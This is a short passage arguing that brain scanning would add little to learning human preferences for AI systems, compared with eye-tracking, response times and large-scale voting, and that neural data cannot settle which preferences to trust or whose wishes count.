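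Much of this information is available without a brain scanner. Eye-tracking shows which attributes a person compares, and *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* applies it to choices between several gambles. Response times, answers to repeated questions and stated reasons cost even less to collect. Brain scanning could not match the scale of Chatbot Arena, which collected 1.8 million votes through a website.

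An AI also can't use brain data to decide which preferences to trust, because researchers identify value signals by how well they match choices. If training someone to attend to a snack changes both their choices and the activity in their orbitofrontal cortex, a scan will match the new choices, but it won't show whether the old ones were a better guide to what the person wants.

Brain data would help even less when people disagree. A perfect measurement of how much each person wanted a detailed or a brief answer would not determine whose wishes should count for more.
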